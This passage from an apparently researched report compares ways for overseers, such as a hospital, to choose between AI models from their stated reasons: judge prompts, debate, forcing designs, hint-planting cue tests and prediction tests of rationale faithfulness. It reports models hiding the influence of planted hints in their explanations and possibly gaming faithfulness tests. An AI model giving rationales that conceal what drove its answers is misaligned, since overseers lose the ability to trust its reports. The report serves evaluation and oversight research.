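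The question about the outcome worked very well for two judges and poorly for the third. The question about overall quality also worked well, and for Qwen3.8-27B it worked much better than the outcome question. Its success came partly from the order of the questions, because the judges rated quality right after considering the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna answered one question per prompt, its AUC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, while its AUC for the outcome stayed at about 0.97. The lower quality AUC was still far above any AUC for the question about truth. The quality question asked how good the explanation was for the person who had been denied, and this wording may have been enough to prompt the judge to consider the outcome.

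The ratings were useful for model selection too. GPT-6 Luna's and Gemma-4-31B's average ratings on the outcome question put the 20 models in almost the same order as the exact calculation, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.98. Choosing models by how often they named a real reason would have favored Gemma-3-12B (88% of explanations) over Gemma-4-31B (80%), even though only 23% of Gemma-3-12B's explanations passed the recourse test, compared with 97% of Gemma-4-31B's.

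Passing the test doesn't guarantee good advice, because an explanation can cite the right facts without saying how to change them. Arunkumar had three of the models tell people what to change, then applied those changes exactly. The request succeeded for 59–64% of the explanations that had passed. The calculation also relies on another language model to list the facts each explanation cites, though its verdict matched a human reader's on 95% of a sample.

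An overseer who wants to use the outcome question must first check whether the judge can answer it. Arunkumar could check this because the rules gave the right answer for every case. The judges also had the full rules, so a capable one could work out what a change would do. A judge reading "opacity in the lower lobe" has no such rules for Model B, so it can't tell from that phrase whether the model would still output "pneumonia" if the opacity were gone.

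## Changing what the overseer sees

Telling an automated judge that an explanation might be persuasive hardly changed its verdicts. An overseer can also change how the reasons are presented, by hiding them at first, writing down a judgement before reading them, reading arguments on both sides, or having two models argue. Any hospital could do this, because none of it requires access to a model's internals. Researchers have tested most of these procedures, but they nearly always measured whether people accept a single answer.

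Any of these procedures could lead people to reject more wrong answers just by making people stricter about every answer, so it again matters whether d′ rises or only c does. The d′ and c values below are approximate and were calculated from published rates.

### Scoring answers before reading the reasons

The simplest procedure is to score each model's answers before seeing its reasons, so that a persuasive reason can't raise the score of a wrong answer. No experiment seems to have tested this on a choice between models. The closest evidence comes from studies of single answers in which some participants saw no reasons.

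Hiding reasons can discard useful information, as it did in the exam study by Palod and colleagues. Suppose an overseer asks readers like theirs to compare a model that is right 80% of the time with one that is right 60% of the time. Without reasons, the readers would accept 59.2% of the first model's answers and 57.9% of the second's. The overseer would need more than 12,000 answers from each model for that gap to reach two standard errors. With reasoning traces, the rates would be 70.8% and 66.6%, and about 1,000 answers from each would be enough. This comparison assumes that both models write equally persuasive traces. If the worse model's traces were persuasive enough to reverse the gap, collecting more answers would make the overseer more confident in the wrong model.

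Hiding only part of the rationale may avoid the dilemma. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked crowd workers to check the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini. They tested ten versions of help from an AI assistant that searched the web. Versions that displayed the assistant's verdict, explanation and confidence led people to over-rely on it. Showing only search results and quotations helped people when the assistant was right and did no harm when it was wrong, so people had become better at telling the two cases apart, not just more cautious.

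The workers were most useful on the 280 sentences, out of 1,918, that the assistant was least confident about. The assistant got 60.5% of those right, while unaided workers got 71.3% right. Leaving these sentences to the workers raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3%, and to 91.3% when they also saw the evidence. As the workers improved with practice, however, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful.

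*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" the answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with 731 people in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance, though only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. The results with search evidence fit this pattern. It seems best to keep whatever the reader can check quickly and leave out anything that is only argument.

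Rationales can also help an overseer choose a model by exposing flaws that test accuracy hides, as the highlights did in the newsgroup experiment by Ribeiro's team. This is a further reason to delay the rationales instead of dropping them. If the overseer scored the answers first and recorded that score separately from any judgement of the rationales, both assessments would be preserved.

### Committing to a judgement first

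A stricter procedure also delays the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three "cognitive forcing functions", which are meant to make people think before they rely on the AI. The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave the estimated reduction in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour as its reasons. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

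Some people saw the advice immediately. In the forcing designs, people had to decide first and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table gives results for choosing which ingredient to remove. The row for meals where the AI was right is calculated from the two rows above it.

| | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
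| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 40% | 72% | 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Forcing functions raised c from about −0.47 to −0.20, so people accepted less advice, both good and bad. They also raised d′ from about 0.2 to 0.5, so people may have become slightly better at telling good advice from bad. Total accuracy hardly changed, because the AI was usually right and people rejected some of its good advice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) also notes that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct predictions. Even with forcing, people did far worse on cases the AI got wrong than people who had no AI.

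The three designs did not differ significantly, so this experiment gives no reason to think that writing down a judgement works better than a 30-second delay. People who enjoy demanding thought gained the most. When the AI was wrong, the share of their replacements that were fully correct rose from 2% to 11%, compared with 3% to 6% for everyone else. Participants who liked and trusted their design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital shouldn't let its staff pick the design they find most pleasant.

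Even when people commit to their own answer before seeing an AI's advice, they still over-rely on it enough to leave room for other measures to help. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had all 400 participants answer logic questions from a law school admission test, and estimate the number of beans in a jar, before they saw advice from GPT-4o. Some then saw the advice with a disclaimer, some with the uncertain words highlighted, and some without a direct answer. These changes reduced over-reliance but generally also made people ignore good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the balance between these two errors, and only on the logic questions.

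Forcing can also fail. *AI Watchdog* mentions a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures did not reduce the bias caused by the AI's recommendations. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites work in which forcing made over-reliance worse. No participant in any of these experiments had to choose between models.

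### Arguments for and against

According to *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), current forcing designs still explain only the machine's own decision. People who are made to think harder therefore get reasons for one answer and none for the alternatives. An obvious remedy is to show arguments for the alternatives too.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this on 80 people. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, that other people had written from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group saw ChatGPT's verdict and explanation. Another saw two ChatGPT texts, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. In the table, "agreed" means that people reached the verdict in ChatGPT's ordinary explanation, whether or not they saw that explanation.

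| What people saw | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| Arguments for and against | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

Compared with the ordinary explanation, arguments on both sides did not change d′ and only made people accept claims less often. This lowered accuracy, because ChatGPT was right about 78% of the claims. For every 100 claims, the added caution prevented about five wrong verdicts but lost about eleven right ones. The same caution would help with a model that is usually wrong, or where a wrong acceptance does much more harm than a wrong rejection. (In the exam study, too, the two-sided text differed from the one-sided text mainly in its effect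 on the criterion.) With only 16 people in each group, small differences in d′ mean little.

The Wikipedia passages did at least as well as the arguments ChatGPT had written from them, but they took 2.5 minutes per claim, compared with one minute for the ordinary explanation. This again suggests that an overseer can hide an argument with little loss if the evidence stays visible and there is time to read it.

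Readers' comments show why two-sided arguments didn't help more. In 41.8% of the comments, readers said they had judged by which side was more convincing, but a model can make the wrong side convincing. For example, one false claim was that Joe Torre ranks third in wins among baseball managers. ChatGPT's supporting text repeated the false ranking and cited Wikipedia for it, while its opposing text correctly said he ranks fifth. Some readers believed the supporting text.

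In another 26.9% of comments, people had noticed that both texts reached the same verdict, because ChatGPT had failed to argue for its assigned side. This clue was useful, but it would be missing with a model that can argue for anything on request. Such a model's two opposing arguments can't both be faithful, and perhaps neither is. Two-sided argument, like commitment, has been tested only on people's decisions about whether to accept an answer.

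### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, each answer has an advocate who can also attack the other side. An early success was *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Two copies of a model argued over a question about a science-fiction story, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. The judge could not read the story but saw quotations from it, which a program had checked. For comparison, other judges questioned a "consultant", a single model arguing for one answer, which was right half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is normally in the same position as the consultant's judge.

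Two later studies used questions on which people already had opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19 and recruited equal numbers of people with mainstream and sceptical views. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used questions about little-known technologies. About half of its judges started, by design, with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners never existed, so their initial accuracy as a group was lower than that of the judges in the other two studies.

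| Share of judges who were right | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 88% | 60% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |

(For the study with stories, "before" refers to judges who had no help from a model.)

Debate improved discrimination in all three studies. A debate judge has to pick one of two answers, so becoming stricter or more lenient can't raise the score. The consultant's judges were too ready to agree. Based on the rates that Rahman and colleagues published, people ended up agreeing with the consultant 84% of the time when it was right and 63% when it was wrong, which gives a d′ of 0.67 and a c of −0.66. When the consultant contradicted people who had started with the right answer, only 49% of them kept it.

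Signal detection theory suggests that most of the benefit of debate comes from having two arguments to compare, and little from the rebuttals. In this theory, someone with a given d′ who hears one argument for each of two answers should pick the right one with probability Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a share. For a d′ of 0.67 this gives 68%, close to the 70.1% that judges reached after a debate. For the judges who couldn't read the stories, the same calculation gives at least 86%, and they reached 88%. These estimates are rough because they treat the two arguments as independent clues and ignore prior beliefs.

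The newer gains are also less certain than the early one. Sceptics in the COVID-19 study were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not significant. In the study by Carro and colleagues, the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was significant, but the rates correspond to only 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies, so the gap between the two final scores could be due to chance. A second group of judges improved from 52.0% to 63.0% after reading a debate, but this was not significant after correction. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy further, but pooling the judges' separate votes, weighted by confidence, raised group accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

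Checked quotations probably explain much of the difference from 2024. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a debater on the wrong side could invent another story. Even true evidence can mislead, since its framing affects how a judge interprets it, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out. Debate may also help less as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier comparison of four oversight games in which debate had the highest success rate, but all four rates fell as the system under oversight got stronger.

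Debate does have one advantage when models are selected by their reasons, because more persuasive debaters can make the judge more accurate. Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive with best-of-N, keeping the arguments that another model rated most persuasive. In debate, this made an AI judge more accurate because it helped the side with the right answer most. With consultants, which argue alone, it made the judge less accurate because it helped arguments for wrong answers most. Nobody has repeated this comparison with human judges, and replacing people with weak AI judges is risky. In the 2026 study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

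In the human studies, people chose between answers rather than between models. Both debaters were copies of one model, and the researchers told each which side to take. A winning argument in such a debate is evidence that the answer is right, but it can't be a faithful account of how a model would have reached that answer on its own. A hospital could stage a debate between Model A and Model B only where they disagree, but in this example both diagnose pneumonia and cite an opacity in the lower lobe.

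### Side by side

If most of the benefit of debate comes from comparison, an overseer might get much of it by seeing two models' answers and reasons side by side. This is the only procedure here that researchers have used for choosing a model, as in the experiments with newsgroup messages and Wikipedia questions. But those experiments had no group that saw one model at a time, so we can't tell whether the display improved discrimination. Side-by-side ranking revealed preferences among the headline assistants that separate ratings had missed, but those preferences had little to do with the quality of the headlines. The display makes differences easier to see, including differences in plausibility, so the controls for belief bias that González and colleagues proposed matter even more when people use it.

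Comparing two systems after using both has a similar weakness. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people prefer the system that serves them better. Participants judged whether the fat content of a plate of food was above a given percentage, with help from two simulated AIs that were each right 75% of the time. One AI listed the ingredients it had recognised, and the other showed four pictures of plates it had classed as similar. Of the 65 people who used both, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more.

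Most people preferred the AI that showed an ingredient list, but they were worse at catching its mistakes. When the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 48% of the time with the ingredient list and 63% of the time with the pictures. When the AI was right, they did about equally well (81% and 78%). These rates give a d′, a measure of how well people told the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, of about 0.8 for the ingredient list and 1.1 for the pictures. An overseer who asked users which AI to buy would therefore have got the one whose mistakes they were less likely to catch. Explanations were still useful, since people who saw them were right 74% of the time overall, compared with 68% for people who saw only the AI's recommendation.

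In a second experiment with the same two kinds of explanation, 183 participants saw the true fat content and had to predict what the AI would decide. This time, 62% preferred the AI that showed pictures. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suspect that people who only have to judge the food can skip an explanation that takes effort, and may even see that effort as a sign of competence, while people who have to predict the AI's decision must use its explanation.

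The researchers rightly present this reversal as a warning against artificial tasks. It also suggests that overseers could predict each model's outputs from its reasons for a while before being asked which model they would choose. Nobody seems to have tried this. In this case, the people who made predictions preferred the AI whose mistakes were easier to catch. The evidence covers only two styles of explanation, and since both AIs were equally accurate, it can't show whether the extra work would help anyone find the more accurate model.

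## Testing stated reasons against behaviour before choosing

A more direct way to check whether a model's stated reasons match its behaviour is to change its input and compare the change in output with what the rationale implied. Hiding reasons, delaying them or having models argue changes what an overseer reads but doesn't test this match. Careful reading doesn't establish it either, since people can barely tell which sentence of a reasoning trace influenced a later one. Researchers mainly use cue tests, in which they plant a hint and check whether the rationale cites it when it changes the answer, and prediction tests, in which someone uses the rationale to predict the model's outputs on other inputs. Both tests measure one model's rationales at a time, so an overseer still has to use the results to choose between models.

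### Planting a hint

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes an early cue test. A program inserted words that changed the model's prediction, and researchers checked whether the model's explanation mentioned those words. In most newer tests, the researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B". If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful rationale should mention the hint. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these switches that the rationale attributes to the hint.

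Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Young cites earlier tests in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged 25% of the hints that changed its answers and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, so much of the difference between the earlier results and Young's must come from how the researchers tested the models rather than from progress in the models.

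How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79.4% of the hints that came from supposedly unauthorised access, 53.9% of those that gave the user's opinion, and only 35.5% of those that made the hinted option look like the model's own earlier answer. Young also cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. If this pattern holds generally, tests with wrong hints will overstate how often models acknowledge shortcuts that usually work, such as the hospital marking that Model B used.

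An overseer who sees only the final answers will miss most of the acknowledgements. A keyword search found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, though answers are also much shorter than traces and leave out many other things.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a related problem. The researchers planted hints in the reasoning trace itself, such as "I should avoid Lincoln". This reliably changed the models' outputs, but DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the planted reasoning in only 35.3% of cases when it was plausible and 5.1% when it was extreme.

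### How much influence stays hidden

A model with a high acknowledgement rate can still produce many misleading rationales. Suppose hints change 60% of one model's answers and its rationales acknowledge 80% of those changes. Its rationales then leave out the hint's influence in 60% × 20% = 12% of all cases. If hints change only 10% of another model's answers and its rationales acknowledge 30% of those changes, they leave out the influence in 10% × 70% = 7% of cases. An overseer would see fewer misleading rationales from the second model, even though its acknowledgement rate makes it look much less faithful.

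*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) separately reports how often a model uses a hint, how often it acknowledges the hint, and how often it uses the hint without acknowledging it (hidden use). The researchers adjusted the internal activity of a small model, Gemma-3 12B, to make it acknowledge hints more often. Acknowledgement rose from 47% to 54% and hidden use fell from 48% to 42%, while overall use of the hint stayed about the same (71% before and 70% after).

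In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) measured hidden use in a more realistic setting. They gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, along with a clue to the user's view. The clue was either in the user's message or in something the model had retrieved with a tool, such as an email. It either stated the view or left the model to infer it.

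All 15 models were less likely to acknowledge that they had tailored their answers when the clue came from a tool than when it came from a user message. They were also less likely to acknowledge it when they had to infer the view. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 points for GLM 5.2 to 77 points for OLMo 3.1-32B, which had the third-highest acknowledgement rate in Young's test, where the hints were in the prompt. An overseer who wants a model to search patient records should therefore test it with hints placed in the records.

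Instructions did not reliably fix the problem. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points. Asking them to name the source of relevant information narrowed it for seven models, but in the Qwen 3.5 family this was mostly because hidden use of clues in user messages increased.

Some of the hidden clue use in this study may not be real. Each scenario came with clues in both directions, so a model that took a side without regard to the clue would match it about half the time, and the actual match rates were 43–58%. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases where the model had taken no firm position without a clue. But a model might still take a firm position for some other reason, and its rationale would not be unfaithful for omitting a clue that had no influence.

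### Why faithfulness scores disagree

The method used to judge whether a rationale acknowledges the hint can change which model looks best. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used three methods to score the traces for the 10,276 answers that hints had changed. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second added a panel of three language models to vote on the traces that the search had missed. In the third, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer. The table shows the acknowledgement rates for six of the 12 models.

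| Model | Phrase search | Search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4% | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4% | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5% | 37.1% | 39.7% |
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first when the panel judged the traces and seventh when Claude Sonnet 4 did. They disagreed mainly about traces that mention a hint without clearly relying on it. When the hint was the user's opinion, the panel accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, and Claude Sonnet 4 accepted only two that the panel rejected. Large differences between models were more stable. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came first or second by every method and Seed-1.6-Flash came last, so an overseer could reasonably act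 on a gap of that size.

Shin (2026), in *Exposure is not manifestation*, found that two other details can change which evaluator looks best. The paper is about detecting behaviours such as flattery in a model's replies, not about rationales. Half of Shin's 720 replies were written under instructions meant to produce the behaviour, but only 61% of that half showed it. A detector might therefore be responding to the instruction (exposure) or to the behaviour (manifestation).

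A small purpose-built model detected exposure better than a large general-purpose judge (AUC 0.804 against 0.718), but the judge was better at detecting manifestation (0.811 against 0.690). The small model was no longer better on exposure when the judge could give a confidence score instead of a yes or no. With either format, switching from exposure to manifestation shifted the difference in AUC by about 0.2 in the judge's favour. The manifestation figures probably favour the judge because another language model decided which replies showed the behaviour.

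A cue test that counts every hint in a prompt as having changed the answer will penalise models for not mentioning hints that had no effect on their answers.

Other tests measure whether a model's answer depends on its trace. Agarwal and colleagues describe early ones in which researchers cut the trace short or put mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the trace. But even when the answer depends on the trace, the trace can leave out a hint that influenced both.

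Some automatic measures can even rank the less faithful model higher. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested three families of measures on two models already ranked for faithfulness by an outside criterion. The models differed by a statistically significant amount on all the measures, but one of them reversed the ranking.

A single run can also mislead, because a model may give a different answer and explanation each time. Herrewijnen and colleagues want tests to allow for this variation. Repeating the original question several times shows how often the answer changes without any hint. Herrewijnen and colleagues also point out that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so an overseer should test the model with the same prompts that people will use.

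### Predicting what the model will do

Cue tests cover only influences that someone thought to plant. Prediction tests check more broadly whether a rationale tells a reader how the model will behave. In Chen, Zhong and colleagues' *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), GPT-4 answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there seldom eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered the opposite. The explanation was sensible and factually correct but misled readers about what the model would do.

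The researchers generated altered questions for each explanation, and people worked out which answer to each, if any, the explanation implied. Precision is the share of those implied answers that matched the model's answers. Precision on yes-or-no questions about general knowledge was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81–84% for GPT-4. Reasoning written before the answer was no more precise than a justification written afterwards.

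For an overseer, the most important result is that choosing the most convincing explanation did not help find the one that best predicted the model's behaviour. People rated the plausibility of four explanations for each question, two from each model. The correlation between plausibility and precision was only 0.01 to 0.02, compared with about 0.38 between different people's plausibility ratings. Each precision score came from only about six altered questions, so a modest relationship would have been hard to detect, but a strong one would probably have shown up.

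Chen and colleagues also checked that their test could detect bad explanations. They took questions the model had answered correctly and made it argue for the answer it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. This check is worth copying, because a test that can't tell deliberately bad explanations from ordinary ones is no use for choosing models.

Precision has a weakness, because a reader might predict many of the model's answers correctly without any explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, therefore compared predictions made with and without it. They divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

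normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on cases such as deciding whether a patient has heart disease. Five language models then predicted how each tested model would answer altered cases, which were real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Seeing the tested model's explanation of its original answer raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. A model's explanations of its own answers helped more than another model's explanations of the same answers, so the benefit didn't come only from good general arguments about the case.

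Some explanations still misled readers. For 5–15% of them, depending on the model, all five predictors got the altered case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, on the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

Mayne and colleagues prefer prediction tests partly because they expect cue tests to stop working as models get better at ignoring hints. This may happen eventually, but hints changed more than 10,000 answers in Young's experiment, and leading closed models still follow some wrong hints. For now, both kinds of test are useful together, because a cue test can expose reliance on a suspected shortcut, while a prediction test may reveal problems that nobody suspected.

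### Human readers gain less

People may benefit less from explanations than language models do. In Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to altered questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Each phase had about 700 predictions, so the improvement amounts to 14 more correct predictions and could easily be due to chance.

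Language models in the same study gained about 15 or 30 points on average, depending on how strong they were. Part of that larger gain may come from the scoring, since the models could decline to guess. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's prediction matched a person's only about 60% of the time. By contrast, Chen and colleagues, who used strict rules for what an explanation implies, found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. An overseer who wants to replace human predictors with a language model should therefore check how often the two agree on the actual task.

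The results also varied with how the researchers altered the questions. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 6 points when the new question included extra context, but lowered it by 2 points when GPT-3.5 wrote the new question. These differences are uncertain because there were only 100 predictions of each type. Still, an overseer should choose the alterations before seeing the results, and they should resemble the differences between cases the model will handle in use.

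### Training models to explain themselves faithfully

Developers can also use these tests to train models. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model answers that Jordan did this to be helpful. The researchers then insert the word "secretly". If the answer changes to say that Jordan wanted to take credit, the model's explanation should mention the secrecy, but if the answer stays the same, it shouldn't.

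The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, by rewarding explanations that mentioned the inserted words when those words had changed the answer and omitted them when they had not. They measured success by the correlation between the words' influence on the answer and their mention in the explanation, so a model can't score well by mentioning everything or nothing. The correlation rose from near zero to as much as 0.664, and reached 0.691 on kinds of questions that were not in the training data.

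Models trained only to predict which words would change their answers learned to do so fairly well, but still failed to mention those words in their explanations. This suggests that a model can have the information needed for a faithful rationale without using it in its explanation.

Cheah and colleagues also looked for signs that the models were gaming the reward, such as copying large parts of the prompt or writing very short explanations, and concluded that they weren't. But the training carried over poorly to other kinds of insertion. After training on random words, Llama improved somewhat on phrases that gave the user's opinion, but training on those phrases didn't improve it on random words. Qwen showed no such transfer.

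Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, had similar results with larger models. They rewarded traces that let another model predict how the answer would change on an altered input. Traces became much better at revealing the influence of hints, gaining 35 points on a score that also penalises false admissions. Predictions improved by only 2 points on more general alterations. The training used hints in favour of an answer, and the benefit did not carry over to hints against one.

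This training discourages a model from concealing its reliance on hints, but not from relying on them. By contrast, showing a reward model the result of a counterfactual test reduced models' reliance on forbidden information without making them more likely to admit using it. A model trained to be faithful may still always defer to a supposed Stanford professor, but the overseer is more likely to find out.

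### A procedure for choosing

An overseer can combine these tests into a procedure for choosing between models, and should write down the steps and the rule for the final choice before seeing any results.

1. Measure each model's accuracy on new cases from the place where people will use it, without looking at the rationales. Set a minimum and drop any model that falls below it.
2. Have one group of readers predict each remaining model's outputs on altered cases after seeing its original answers, and another group do the same with the rationales as well. Include alterations that remove suspected shortcuts.
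3. Run the same test on planted models, whose flaws are known because someone trained them that way. Some should give convincing reasons for bad reasoning, and some should give odd reasons for good reasoning. If the test can't tell these models apart, don't use it to choose between the real ones.
4. Have experts check whether the reasons that predict a model's behaviour are acceptable. Choose among the models that pass, giving preference to those whose behaviour readers can predict best.

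Suppose a hospital applies this test to two new pneumonia models, Model C and Model D. It covers markers on the films, removes opacities, or substitutes a film of a similar patient from another hospital. The results are as follows.

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new films | 90% | 90% |
| Readers' rating of its reasons | 4.5 out of 5 | 3.4 out of 5 |
| Correct predictions without reasons | 60% | 60% |
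| Correct predictions with reasons | 62% | 78% |
| Normalised gain | 5% | 45% |

A hospital that went by the ratings would buy Model C, even though its reasons barely help readers predict what it will do. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations similarly made people more confident but hardly more accurate. With 400 independent predictions in each condition, each gain has a margin of error of 6 or 7 points, so Model C's gain could be zero while Model D's clearly isn't.

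Whether the hospital should buy Model D depends on why readers marked down its reasons. If they found the reasons dull or badly written, Model D is the better choice. But suppose they objected because the reasons often mention that the film came from a portable machine, which staff use for patients too ill to leave their beds. The prediction test suggests that Model D does rely on this shortcut, so the hospital should reject it. Model C may use the same shortcut without saying so, and the hospital should test it on films where the shortcut fails.

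The overseer should look at both the gain and the final accuracy, because the gain measures how informative the reasons are and the final accuracy measures how well readers can predict what the model will do. If readers could predict a third model's outputs 90% of the time without any reasons, that model would be more predictable than Model D even if its reasons added nothing.

### How many judgements and how many models

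The hospital may also want to know whether people who follow this procedure really choose better models. Suppose they pick the better model of a planted pair 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance threshold, the hospital needs

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / 0.1]² ≈ 194

independent judgements. Judgements of the same pair aren't independent, because a pair that is easy for one reader is usually easy for others. If m readers judge each pair and their judgements have a correlation of ρ, the total is worth only 1/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) as many independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 200 judgements from 20 readers on each of 10 pairs are worth about 30 independent judgements. The same number from two readers on each of 100 pairs is worth about 154.

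Most of the experiments in which people chose between models used only one or two pairs of models. They can reliably show how people respond to those models, but researchers would learn little about other models by adding more readers. Reusing a scenario creates the same problem, and Gema and colleagues dealt with it by calculating their margins of error from whole scenarios instead of single answers.

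### What the procedure could miss

No published study seems to have run all of these steps. Mayne and colleagues measured prediction gains for many models, but language models made the predictions and nobody chose a model. Hong and Roth used human readers but only one model. Im's team planted a flawed model and asked people which one they would deploy, without first testing whether the explanations were faithful. Arunkumar's automated judges came close to the final step by ranking 20 models almost correctly, but they had the full rules behind every decision. We therefore don't know whether the whole procedure helps people choose better models than accuracy tests alone do.

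A rationale that predicts behaviour well may still be unfaithful, because it can name the wrong one of two facts that always occur together, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof. The overseer can separate such facts only if someone suspects they are different. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones. The detector Wen's team tried worked far better on planted flaws than on those from ordinary training.

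The tests also become less informative once developers train on them. The training methods described above improved scores far more on familiar kinds of hints and alterations than on some unfamiliar ones, so a model could pass a published cue test and still leave other influences out of its stated reasons. An overseer should keep some cues private, change them regularly, and ask developers which tests they used in training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* argues that no single measure suffices for every task, which is another reason to vary the tests.

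Comparing Model C and Model D this way, with 400 predictions in each condition, requires 1,600 predictions, or about 53 hours of reading at two minutes each. Planted models take even more work, because someone has to train them and confirm that they have the intended flaws. A single hospital probably couldn't do this, but a regulator or a group of hospitals could build one set of planted models and use it to check the tests for many purchases.
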